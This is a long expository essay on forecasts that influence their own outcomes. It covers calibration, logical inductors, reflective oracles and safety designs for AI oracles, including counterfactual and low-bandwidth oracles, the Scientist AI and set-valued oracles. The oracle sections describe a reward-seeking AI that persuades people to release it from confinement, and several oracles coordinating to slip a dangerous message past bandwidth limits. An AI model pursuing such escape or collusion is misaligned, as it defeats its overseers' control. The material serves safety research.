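The result of a smooth test depends on how differently it weights the two forecasts. A bell-shaped weighting with a standard deviation of ten percentage points gives an error of at most 0.003 here, wherever it is centred. A bell a hundred times narrower would give an error of about 0.2, but the forecaster could pass that test too by using 49.999% and 50.001%. For any continuous test fixed in advance, forecasts close enough to 50% will pass.

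The last row shows a different kind of failure. Strict alternation is a pattern, and anyone who knows the date could make money from it. The forecaster can remove the pattern by tossing a coin every morning to choose between the two numbers. The coin toss doesn't change the two rows above, because the world reacts to whichever number comes up.

*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, and Finite Recall* (Foster and Hart, 2015) proposes scoring forecasters by combining nearby forecasts in this way, and proves that a deterministic method can then guarantee calibration even if the forecasts leak before the outcome is determined. This seems a sensible standard for most readers, since they wouldn't act differently on 49.9% and 50.1%. It is least reassuring for people who react to tiny differences, such as the officials with a threshold at 50%, though such people are the reason it is needed. The officials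 act differently on the two forecasts, and for them both are about as misleading as a forecast of 50% can be.

### Calibration for patients who react

A hospital that predicts heart disease needs more than one correct average. It wants its forecasts to be right for smokers, for women over sixty, for patients it considers low-risk, and so on. Computer scientists call this multicalibration. Perdomo defines a performative version for outcomes that depend on the forecast. Let x be what the hospital knows about a patient, p the forecast, and y the outcome. Each test c assigns a weight c(x, p) from −1 to 1 to every combination of patient and forecast. The forecaster is multicalibrated to within ε if

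|average of c(x, p)(y − p)| ≤ ε

for every test c on a chosen list. If the list contains only the test that gives everyone a weight of 1, the average forecast has to match the average outcome, which is how Perdomo interprets what Simon and Grunberg and Modigliani were asking for. If one test gives smokers a weight of 1 and everybody else 0, the forecasts also have to be right on average for smokers. For outcomes that either happen or don't, this is equivalent to saying that no test on a corresponding list can distinguish the real outcomes from fake ones drawn at random with the forecast probabilities.

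Perdomo shows how to get such a forecaster in two stages. The first stage is "online", meaning the forecaster handles one patient at a time. In each round, it commits to a rule for turning x into p, then the next patient arrives, hears a forecast, and does or doesn't fall ill. A method such as K29 keeps the errors on every test small against any opponent, including patients and doctors who react to forecasts in some unknown way. In the second stage, called "batch", the hospital stops learning after n patients. For each new patient, it uses one of its n past rules, picked at random.

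With K29 and a list of N tests, the final error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√(N/n) + 4√((ln N + ln(1/δ))/n).

For 100 tests and 99% confidence, this gives an upper limit of about 2.2 percentage points after a million patients and 22 points after 10,000, though the actual errors may be much smaller. But ε is an average over all patients, including those with no weight in the test. If a test concerns a tenth of the patients, the forecasts for that group could be off by 22 points on average even when ε is 2.2 points.

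The error falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many patients. No method can improve on this rate, because the error in estimating a coin's bias falls no faster, even though the coin doesn't react to forecasts. Perdomo also puts no condition on how the outcome depends on the forecast, so his theorem, unlike the guarantees for retraining, covers people who act on a fixed cutoff, such as school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below it. As in defensive forecasting, the tests must be continuous instead, because K29 requires each c(x, p) to vary continuously with p.

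The theorem still has several conditions. The outcomes have to lie within fixed limits. The forecasts may change the outcomes but not the features, so the theorem doesn't apply if patients start to hide their smoking because of what the system predicts about smokers. Each outcome may depend on that patient's own forecast but not on anyone else's, which fits heart disease better than banks, where a run on one can start a run on the next. People have to keep reacting in the same way after the hospital stops learning. Somebody also has to let the hospital give forecasts to n real patients and wait for the results, even though the early forecasts may be poor.

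### When calibration leads to the worst forecast

Two calibrated forecasters can have very different squared errors, (y − p)². In an example by Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. A forecaster who correctly alternates between 100% and 0% has an average squared error of 0, while one who always says 50% has 0.25. (The quadratic score is 1 minus twice the squared error.) The average squared error is the sum of the miscalibration and the variation in outcomes among days with the same forecast. For the second forecaster, the miscalibration is zero and the variation is 0.25.

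When forecasts have no influence, more tests can fix this. Vovk and colleagues let the sceptic's bets depend on whatever else is known, and a sceptic who knows yesterday's weather would quickly get rich betting against someone who forecasts 50% every day. More tests may not be enough for performative forecasts, because a forecaster might pass them all and still not be a good one.

Perdomo constructs a world where this hope fails. There are no features, and the reaction function is

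g(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and g(p) = p − 0.01 if p > 0.5.

Suppose every forecast is wrong by exactly one percentage point, so that no self-consistent answer exists. A forecaster who chooses with a coin toss between 50% and a number just above it will pass every continuous calibration test to within a tiny error, because the two forecasts err in opposite directions and the errors cancel. But the outcomes are about as uncertain as a coin toss, and the forecast is practically the same every time, so it explains none of the variation in them.

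| Forecast | Resulting probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.0100 |
| 25% | 26% | 0.1925 |
| 49% | 50% | 0.2501 |
| 50% or slightly more, by coin toss | about 50% | about 0.2500 |
| 75% | 74% | 0.1925 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.0100 |

The calibrated forecaster has the worst squared error possible in this world, except that forecasts around 49% and 51% are worse by 0.0001. An online method would reach the same forecast by correcting its mistakes. Below 50%, the event happens slightly more often than forecast, so the corrections push the forecast up, and above 50% they push it down.

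A forecaster who tolerates a calibration error of one percentage point can say 0% every time and have a squared error of 0.01. A forecaster who insists on a smaller calibration error has to stay near 50%, where the squared error is 25 times as large. In most situations, an almost perfectly calibrated forecaster has little to gain from changing the forecast, but here removing the last percentage point of calibration error means losing nearly all of the accuracy. A forecast of 0% does well because it nearly prevents the event, whether the event is a bank run or a recovery.

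Perdomo also proves that forecasts that pass the right tests are performatively stable, at least compared with any alternative rules the tests include. In the example, forecasting 0% would work very well. But the tests only use data from forecasts near 50%, and half of those recorded events happened, so 0% looks like a terrible forecast.

### The floor at 0.25

Dawid's world has no good forecast, whereas Perdomo's has one that calibration leads away from. In Dawid's world, if the forecast p is below 1/2, the event happens and the squared error is (1 − p)², which is more than 0.25. If p is 1/2 or more, the event doesn't happen and the squared error is p², which is at least 0.25. Randomising only averages errors that are all at least 0.25, so no forecaster can get below 0.25. Forecasting 50% every time gets exactly 0.25 in any world, because the squared error is the same whether or not the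 event happens.

The forecaster who uses 49.9% and 50.1% has a squared error of 0.251. All of this error counts as miscalibration if we check each number separately, but practically all of it counts as remaining uncertainty if we round to whole percentages. Smoother tests can shift error between the two, but they can't reduce the total.

It doesn't help either if the world has to move before the random draw. The world can then decide each outcome by tossing a fair coin, which gives a forecast of p an expected squared error of 0.25 + (p − 0.5)². A forecaster who uses Foster and Vohra's approach will be calibrated, and will have learned to say roughly 50%. Against a sufficiently hostile world, the lowest expected squared error a forecaster can guarantee is therefore 0.25, which anyone can get by always forecasting 50% without looking at any data.

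If smooth tests define validity, a forecaster can therefore always give a valid forecast, but not always a useful one. However, the floor on squared error applies to the worst case. Rain doesn't respond to forecasts, and most people who read forecasts don't try to make them wrong. Squared error also doesn't measure how a forecast helps people. In the Covid example, a forecast of 51% prevents the outbreak, even though its squared error of about 0.26 is slightly worse than the floor.

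The lowest possible squared error depends on the threshold. If the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 80%, a forecaster can say 79.9% every day, and the event will always happen. The squared error is then only about 0.04. This forecaster isn't calibrated, though, because events forecast at 79.9% should fail to happen about one time in five.

### Sentences and programs about their own forecasts

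Logicians and computer scientists found the same rule when they asked how a program should reason about itself. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements long before anyone can prove or refute them. The paper treats the algorithm's probability for a statement on a given day as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader who uses a fast enough program and risks only a limited amount of money can make unlimited profits.

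We can ask such an algorithm about the sentence "on day n, the algorithm will give this sentence a probability below 80%". The sentence is true if the probability is below 80% and false otherwise, so no probability is right, as in Dawid's example with a different threshold. *Logical Induction* proves that over a long series of such sentences, the probability approaches 80%. The probability is the price in a market. Traders who find it too low buy, which raises it and makes the sentence less likely to be true, and traders who find it too high sell, with the opposite effect. Each trader has to adjust their purchases continuously as the price changes, so when the price is extremely close to 80%, none of them can act on which side it is on. The share of true sentences keeps returning to about 80%, and no fast trading program can find a bias in the price.

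The continuous traders serve the same purpose as Vovk and colleagues' continuous sceptic, and they cause the same loss of accuracy. If four fifths of the sentences are true, a probability near 80% has an average squared error of 0.16. Saying 79.9% every day would make every sentence true and reduce the squared error to 0.04, but the traders would earn 20.1 cents on every share, so a logical inductor can't do it for long.

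The guarantee is also weak in practice. It covers the long run but not any particular day, so if all of a logical inductor's probabilities on day 23 were replaced with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their bounds on how soon the guarantee takes effect are poor and that the algorithm is impractical.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) deals with self-reference by randomising. Its "oracle" is a theoretical device, not an AI system, that programs can query while they run. A program can query whether the probability that some program M outputs 1 is greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but may answer at random if it is exactly p. M can also query the oracle, even about itself.

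Suppose M asks the oracle whether M will output 1 with a probability above 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong every time. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, M outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. With a threshold of 80%, the oracle would have to answer yes a fifth of the time.

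Here M gets the answer before it acts, as a newspaper's readers do. The oracle stays correct because its answers are about M's overall probability of outputting 1, not what M will do this time. Anyone who took "yes" to mean that M was about to output 1 would be wrong every time, as would anyone who used the forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% to guess what would happen that day.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle of this kind exists for all programs that are certain to finish and output 0 or 1. No ordinary program can compute such an oracle exactly. But according to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), a reflective oracle can be limit computable, meaning that a program can approximate it with guesses that eventually converge, but can never tell how close they are. The paper's definition also covers programs that may never finish.

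Reflective oracles are meant to let programs reason about one another without an infinite regress. Two players who each try to simulate the other, like Holmes and Moriarty, never finish. If they both consult a reflective oracle instead and choose the action with the higher expected payoff, they play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither could do better by changing only their own. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles in the same way for players who are unsure about each other's strategies. But many games have several equilibria, and Fallenstein and colleagues show that for each equilibrium, there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to choose it. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which one the players get, just as accuracy alone didn't determine which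 of the bank's three honest forecasts the newspaper would print.

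## Designs that remove the influence or the choice

A newspaper whose forecasts can ruin a bank could try to build an AI system that gains nothing from influencing readers. It could also accept the influence and remove the system's freedom to choose among self-consistent answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two oracle designs of the first kind. The paper deliberately assumes the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that seeks only to maximize its reward. It also assumes that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would eventually get people to release it from confinement, which would bring it the highest reward. Such an oracle would give that answer to every question unless its designers changed the rewards it can get or the answers it can give.

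### Rewarding only unread answers

In their first design, the counterfactual oracle, a random device erases a small share of the answers after the oracle has given them. No human ever sees an erased answer. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule. If the device does not erase the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is therefore

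R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity the question was about, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 if the device erased the answer and 0 if it didn't.

The oracle's answer affects its reward only when I = 1, and then nobody reads the answer, so F does not depend on it. Proper scoring rules rely on this independence, and with it restored, the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that persuaded people to release the oracle would earn nothing, because people only see answers whose reward is zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which nothing that happens in the actual world influences the reward.

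Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecasts, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people read them, each company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of its forecast. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For a company that would have earned 6, a fully trained network forecasts 6, and the company then earns 7.8. The self-consistent forecast is 10.5. Averaged over all the companies, the squared error on published forecasts is about 19, a typical miss of 4.4, and more training of the same kind cannot reduce it.

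This matters less when people ask about a danger they hope to prevent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that forecasts of risks ought to be self-negating, meaning that people hear them and prevent the predicted harm. An engineer who asks whether a dam will burst mainly wants to know whether it will burst if nobody acts. But the answer doesn't include how much danger will remain after people hear the warning, which anyone living below the dam would want to know.

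### Waiting for feedback

The oracle doesn't learn from the answers people read. If a newspaper asked about one bank every morning, 300 outcomes would still leave an uncertainty of almost three percentage points about a probability near one half.

| Share of answers erased | Questions needed for 300 scores, on average | Time at one question a day | Chance of no score in the first 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
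| 0.1% | 300,000 | 821 years | 90% |
| 1% | 30,000 | 82 years | 37% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 8 years | 0.003% |

The newspaper loses about 300 answers in every row. A higher erasure rate shortens the wait, but it leaves fewer readable answers for each one lost. Training the system first on events from before the newspaper published any forecasts could also shorten the wait, since nobody had read an answer then either. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that erases no answers. The system instead works out its answer for an imagined world where nobody reads it. People can read every answer, but the answers are only as good as the system's model of that imagined world.

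Someone must also be able to judge an erased answer. This is easy when the question is whether a bank run will happen. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, doctors have to test the treatment even when the answer has been erased, or the automatic system cannot score the answer.

Using several oracles causes a further problem, because each may predict a world influenced by the others' answers. If the newspaper asks a second oracle the same question after an erasure, the first may have predicted a world in which people read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. If two oracles' answers each have an independent 1% chance of being erased, both go unread on average only once in 10,000 questions. If ten newspapers each had an oracle, each oracle would predict a world influenced by the other nine, unless the newspapers agreed to erase their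 answers on the same days.

### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no, which is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. For longer answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The oracle must maximize only the reward for its current answer, since otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many answers.

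This design can handle some questions that an automatic system could not score. For example, an oracle might pick the most promising research project from a list. People then fund that project and another drawn at random, judge the results, perhaps subjectively, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers protects people from persuasion, but the answer can still influence the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer on the list is best. Asking whether there will be a run on the bank with self-consistent answers at 10%, 60% and 90% doesn't meet this condition. If readers take "yes" to mean a 90% chance of a run and "no" to mean 10%, either answer will be right nine times out of ten, and the oracle's choice between them will largely determine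 whether the bank survives.

The short list also fails if several oracles coordinate. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. If they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle, neither oracle gains from cooperating. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle might do better by sending half of a 10-bit message that gets them both released. Two copies of the same system might do this without communicating, because each could work out what the other would write.

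### Training that ignores consequences

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without goals of its own. It could assist researchers, or act as a guardrail that estimates the harm another AI system's planned action might cause.

The main safeguard is a restriction on training that *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls consequence invariance. Developers cut off any training signal that would carry information about what a prediction led to. This goes further than a stop-gradient, which only changes how the training program calculates its adjustments. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also forbids developers from choosing between saved versions of a system by how accurate they were after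 deployment. That kind of selection introduced steering in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Developers may still add later events to the data for a future system, but only as ordinary observations.

The system still has to model its influence, or its forecasts will be wrong. Fornasiere and colleagues propose training it on questions of the form "what would be the probability of this event if you were to output q?", for many values of q. In the bank example, the correct answers are values of the reaction function f(q). These questions resemble conditional forecasts, except that the condition is the system's own output instead of a reader's decision.

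Bengio and colleagues require the system to treat this output as an intervention, as though someone had set it from outside. A reader who sees a newspaper print 90% will probably infer that the bank was already in trouble. The system must not draw this inference from its own hypothetical output, because printing a number can affect only what happens afterward.

This arrangement has two layers. The inner one, the Predictor, estimates probabilities, and the outer one, the Scaffold, decides what to release. The Scaffold looks for a forecast that the Predictor would still endorse after release, which is the condition f(p) = p with the Predictor's estimate in place of f. If there are several, the Scaffold picks one using written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. A guardrail also withholds any forecast whose release would raise the log-odds of a specified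 harm by some threshold or more. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).)

If no forecast satisfies the condition, the Scaffold can release the one with the smallest gap between forecast and result, but a written criterion like this can still be a bad one. Suppose an outbreak is certain unless officials prevent it, and they act only if its forecast probability is above 50%. The gap is smallest at exactly 50%, so the officials do nothing and the outbreak happens. The guardrail would not reject this forecast, because the outbreak would also have happened with no forecast. A Scaffold that prioritized preventing harm would announce slightly more than 50%, and the officials would prevent the outbreak.

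The more serious difficulty is learning f. A newspaper that has never printed a number above 20% has no record of what happens after it prints 90%. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions influence outcomes and including the results in the training data, but it is unclear how much a system could learn about bank runs from toy situations.

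### What the 2026 safety argument proves

Bengio and colleagues also ask whether training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with never releasing a prediction. They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Their theorem is that, at every step of training,

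probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The theorem holds because training multiplies the share of dangerous Predictors in each band by at most C. That share is therefore at most C × R, and so is its average over the bands. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The theorem assumes only that C is finite, so the case for safety depends on less formal arguments that C and R are both small.

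Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot and fails to notice that the chatbot is slowly harming its users. In their example, this failure takes 100 misjudgements for each of 100 users, and 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given misjudgement. If the errors were independent, the fraction of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this number only as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence.

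The independence assumption seems the weakest part of this argument. A neural network uses the same learned features for similar questions, so a single flaw, such as failing to recognise gradual manipulation, could produce all 10,000 misjudgements. If 1% of the Predictors in a band had this flaw, R would be at least 1%.

The case for a small C is that training never rewards a Predictor for what its forecasts bring about, so nothing should draw it towards the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally, as a symmetry, and illustrate it with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the system announces a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the actual probability, so the system could steer the marker by choosing its forecasts. The symmetry requires any pull towards position 5 to be matched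 by an equal pull towards −5. A system that satisfies it therefore can't bring the marker to 5 from every starting position, but it can bring the marker to 0, because a pull towards the centre is symmetric. Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will probably make lopsided errors.

The theorem measures harm by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given the training data, so the guarantee doesn't cover dangers the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues also assume that this ideal reasoner would itself be safe when deployed behind the guardrail. They exclude honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and interactions between several Predictors. Developers could disprove a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but no such search could prove that R is small. *AI Safety* (2026) treats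 the Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. The person asking knows they will read it, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes the wrong world. The objection seems right for a depositor, but less so for someone who asks about a danger in order to prevent it. It also doesn't apply to questions of the form "if you were to output q", which concern worlds where people do read the answer.

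Heitzig wants to remove the oracle's choice but keep its influence, because people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by it. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, 80% or 90%, that number becomes correct. Picking one of them would be a decision about her company, and her question gives no basis for it. Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead.

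The reaction function f now takes sets as input, so f(C) is the probability of success after the oracle announces the set C. If the oracle announces a single number p, this probability is f({p}), which Heitzig writes as g(p). The baseline is f(∅), the probability of success when the oracle declines to answer.

Requiring only that f(C) be a member of C would still leave the oracle with a choice. The sets {10%} and {90%} both meet this requirement and have no number in common, so there is no single smallest acceptable set. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 100% always meets it too, but gives the founder no information.

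Heitzig's stronger requirement allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Someone who reads "10% to 40%" may decide to plan on 10%. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

which means that C contains exactly the probabilities that can result when readers adopt some part C′ of the answer and act on it. No way of narrowing the answer down can then make it wrong, and it includes no probability that couldn't arise in this way. The empty set counts as a part, so every strongly self-consistent answer includes the baseline.

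There is always a smallest such answer. Let F(C) be the right-hand side of the equation. Adding numbers to C can only add numbers to F(C), because a larger set has more parts. Knaster and Tarski proved that a function with this property has a smallest fixed point. The proof uses every set C for which F(C) lies inside C. There is at least one, the set of all probabilities. Let M be the set of numbers that all these sets share. M lies inside each such C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. F(M) therefore lies inside M. It follows that F(F(M)) lies inside F(M), so F(M) is also one of these sets, and M lies inside it. M and F(M) are therefore equal. Any other strongly self-consistent set is also one of these sets, so it contains M.

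This proof does not use continuity, so Heitzig's oracle has an answer even for the officials with a threshold at 50%. If they hear nothing, an outbreak is certain, so the answer must include 100%. If they hear 100%, they prevent the outbreak, so the answer must also include 0%. The smallest strongly self-consistent answer is {0%, 100%}, which is correct but uninformative, because everyone already knew that there would either be an outbreak or not.

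### What the founder hears

For single numbers, Heitzig's startup has the reaction function

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1),

and the baseline is 40%. Forecasts between 10% and 80% lead to results below the forecast, and forecasts between 80% and 90% to results above it. If the oracle announces a set whose midpoint is m and whose lowest and highest numbers differ by w, the result is (1 − 0.6w)g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4. A wider set unsettles the founder and pulls the result towards the baseline.

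Heitzig finds the smallest answer by starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding results. The baseline contributes 40%. Announcing 40% gives 31%, announcing 31% and 40% together gives 27%, and so on. He ends up with the range from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. The answer leaves out 80% and 90% because a process that starts at 40% never gets past 80%.

A second version treats all the self-consistent numbers alike. It takes the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline as well as 10%, 80% and 90%. That set is the whole range from 10% to 90%. In both versions a rule determines the answer, so the oracle has nothing to choose. But the designers still have to choose the rule, and their choice would greatly change what the founder hears.

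Since scattered points are awkward to report, Heitzig also considers oracles that may only report intervals. His theorem requires the function g to be continuous and never fall as p rises. It also requires that announcing a set never lead to a result outside the range of results that its members would produce separately. Under these conditions, the smallest interval answer runs from the baseline a to the limit of the sequence a, g(a), g(g(a)) and so on. A newspaper that started at the baseline and retrained after every round would reach the same limit.

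The startup example fails the second condition near the top of the scale, where announcing 95% to 100% leads to 92.7% but announcing 95% alone leads to 93.3%. Its smallest interval answer is still 10% to 40%, because announcing any set of numbers within this range leads to a result within it.

The rule makes forecasts less useful when there was no choice to remove. The bridge with f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p has a baseline of 80% and only one self-consistent forecast, 50%. A station limited to intervals would have to include 80%, and then 32%, the result of announcing 80%. If announcing a range meets the second condition, the smallest interval answer is 32% to 80%, which is much less useful to a driver than an accurate forecast of 50%. Heitzig proves that his answer shrinks to a single number when the announcement has no effect, but it may remain an interval when there is only one self-consistent number.

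Heitzig leaves open what the smallest answer looks like in general, when it equals the wider, even-handed one, and which of the two is the better standard. He also asks how to estimate f for answers the oracle never gives, since each event shows the result of only one announcement. The Scientist AI faces the same problem. He suggests that his rule could help the Scientist AI's Scaffold deal with several self-consistent forecasts, but the rule produces a set and a Scaffold releases a single output.

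### Two banks

Suppose the bank with self-consistent answers at 10%, 60% and 90% has a 40% chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. The second bank is the earlier one with f(p) = 0.45 + 0.5p, which has a baseline of 50% and only one self-consistent answer, 90%. The Scientist AI's Scaffold prefers the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of a run, and its guardrail withholds any forecast that raises the log-odds of a run by 1 or more. The set-valued oracle reports the smallest interval, and readers' reactions to intervals meet Heitzig's second condition.

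| Design | Answer for the first bank | Resulting chance of a run | Answer for the second bank | Resulting chance of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 40% | 35.5% | 50% | 70% |
| Scientist AI | 10% | 10% | none | 50% |
| Set-valued oracle | 10% to 40% | 10% to 35.5% | 50% to 90% | 70% to 90% |

The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to harm the second bank, but its forecast still raises the chance of a run by 20 percentage points and is wrong by the same amount. The set-valued oracle answers correctly but does at least as much damage, because any reaction to the interval must lie between the reactions to 50% and 90%.

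The Scientist AI does best in both cases. It withholds the 90% forecast because releasing it would raise the log-odds from 0 to about 2.2. But this works only if f is available to it and someone has specified that a bank run is a harm. And if readers know that the newspaper withholds forecasts that would make a run more likely, a missing forecast is itself a warning, and the chance of a run may not stay at 50%. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding a prediction is the cautious option, and say that cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. The counterfactual oracle's erasures don't have this problem, because they happen at random and reveal nothing about the bank. A newspaper with a guardrail could also withhold some harmless forecasts at random, but it would have to withhold many before readers stopped treating a missing forecast as a warning.

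## Systems that recommend or choose

A driver who opens a navigation app wants to know which road to take, and she cares about the probability of a jam only because it helps her decide. Many AI systems similarly recommend routes, treatments or investments, and some act on their choice without asking anyone. Such a system has to judge how good each option will be after people follow the recommendation, which can be very different from how good it was before.

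### Two roads into town

Suppose 1,000 drivers go into town every morning by one of two roads, and each road takes 20 + n/50 minutes when n drivers use it. This morning, 600 plan to take road A and 400 plan to take road B. An app tells everyone that B is faster. Whether B turns out to be faster depends on how many of the 600 switch to it.

| Drivers who switch to B | Time on A | Time on B |
|---|---|---|
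| 0 | 32 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 60 | 30.8 minutes | 29.2 minutes |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 300 | 26 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 600 | 20 minutes (empty) | 40 minutes |

The recommendation stays correct only if fewer than 100 drivers switch. An app with few users can look up the faster road, but the same method fails once the app becomes popular. If everyone follows the recommendation, the recommended road takes 40 minutes, twice as long as the empty one. The same thing happens without a recommendation if 1,000 self-driving cars run the same software and each picks the road that looks emptier.

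An app that everyone follows has to split the drivers, for example by sending odd number plates to A and even ones to B. With 500 drivers on each road, both take 30 minutes. A driver who switched would be the 501st on the other road and take 30.02 minutes, so nobody gains by ignoring the advice. The app could also tell each driver to toss a coin. The number of drivers on each road would then typically be within about 16 of 500, which changes the trip by at most about 20 seconds.

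No public advice gets every driver into town in less than 30 minutes. If n drivers take A, the average trip takes

30 + (n − 500)²/25,000 minutes.

This is never below 30, so the drivers can't all beat 30 minutes.

Game theorists call this a congestion game, because the travel time on each road depends only on how many people use it. The even split is a Nash equilibrium. In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has an equilibrium in which nobody needs to choose at random. Suppose drivers switch roads one at a time, each only if it shortens her own trip. For each road, add up the travel times with one driver, two drivers, and so on up to its current number, then add the results for all the roads. Each switch lowers this total by exactly the time the driver saves. There are only finitely many ways to divide the drivers, so the switching must stop. A route planner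 that has the travel-time formulas therefore always has a self-consistent recommendation to give, even though each road must have a whole number of drivers, as long as it can give different drivers different advice.

Self-consistent advice can still be bad. In a variant of a 1920 example by the economist Arthur Pigou, road B is a long detour that always takes 40 minutes, while A still takes 20 + n/50 minutes. The only advice that no driver has reason to ignore sends practically everyone to A, which then takes 40 minutes too. If the app sent 500 drivers to B instead, the others would save ten minutes and nobody would lose any time. But each driver sent to B could get into town in about 30 minutes by taking A.

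### The El Farol bar

In 1994, the economist Brian Arthur published a similar puzzle named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Every Thursday, 100 people decide separately whether to go, and they enjoy the evening only if fewer than 60 turn up. If everyone believes a public forecast, all 100 go when it predicts fewer than 60 visitors, and nobody goes when it predicts 60 or more. The forecast is wrong either way, as in the Covid example.

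A recommendation can work where a forecast fails. The bar could publish a list of 59 names. Those 59 people would enjoy their evening, and anyone else who came would make the bar too crowded, so nobody would have a reason to ignore the list. Unlike in the two-road example, people would be treated unequally unless the list changed every week. The bar could instead ask each person to come with a probability of about 59%. If people mind a crowded evening as much as they enjoy a good one, nobody would have a reason to refuse, but the bar would be too crowded on nearly half of Thursdays.

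Arthur used a computer simulation to study how people would manage without such advice. Each simulated person had several rules of thumb for predicting attendance, such as last week's number or an average of recent weeks, and followed whichever had lately been the most accurate. Attendance soon fluctuated around 60. This worked because people used different rules. If they had all used the same one, they would all have gone or all stayed home.

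### A separate forecast for each option

A system can forecast what will happen under each option and let the user choose, instead of recommending one. In the Covid example, the conditional forecast is that there will be many infections if the officials do nothing and few if they order social distancing. This forecast is correct whatever the officials do after reading it.

Boeken and colleagues call the outcome "forecast-invariant" if its probability, once the action is given, doesn't depend on the forecast:

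P(outcome | action, forecast) = P(outcome | action).

This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing unseen influences both the action and the outcome. The condition is also necessary if we know only which things can influence which, and not how. Boeken and colleagues prove that for any causal diagram that violates the condition, there is a possible world that fits the diagram but has no correct conditional forecast.

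It can fail in two ways. The public may also read the forecast and stay home voluntarily, so that the number of infections without an official order depends on the forecast. Or the officials may have alarming hospital reports that the forecaster hasn't seen. If they order distancing after a reassuring forecast, the reports were probably very bad, so "infections given distancing" will be higher after a reassuring forecast than after a frightening one, even though the forecast didn't cause the difference.

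The forecaster can deal with the first problem by adding people's own behaviour to the conditions, but must then make more forecasts. On the two roads, "A takes 20 + n/50 minutes if n drivers use it" is correct whatever the app announces, whereas the accuracy of "A takes 30 minutes if you use it" depends on how the other drivers respond to the app. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant without saying what she would order. If the forecast is that she won't enjoy her meal, she may order something cheap and make the forecast come true.

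### An adviser paid for accuracy

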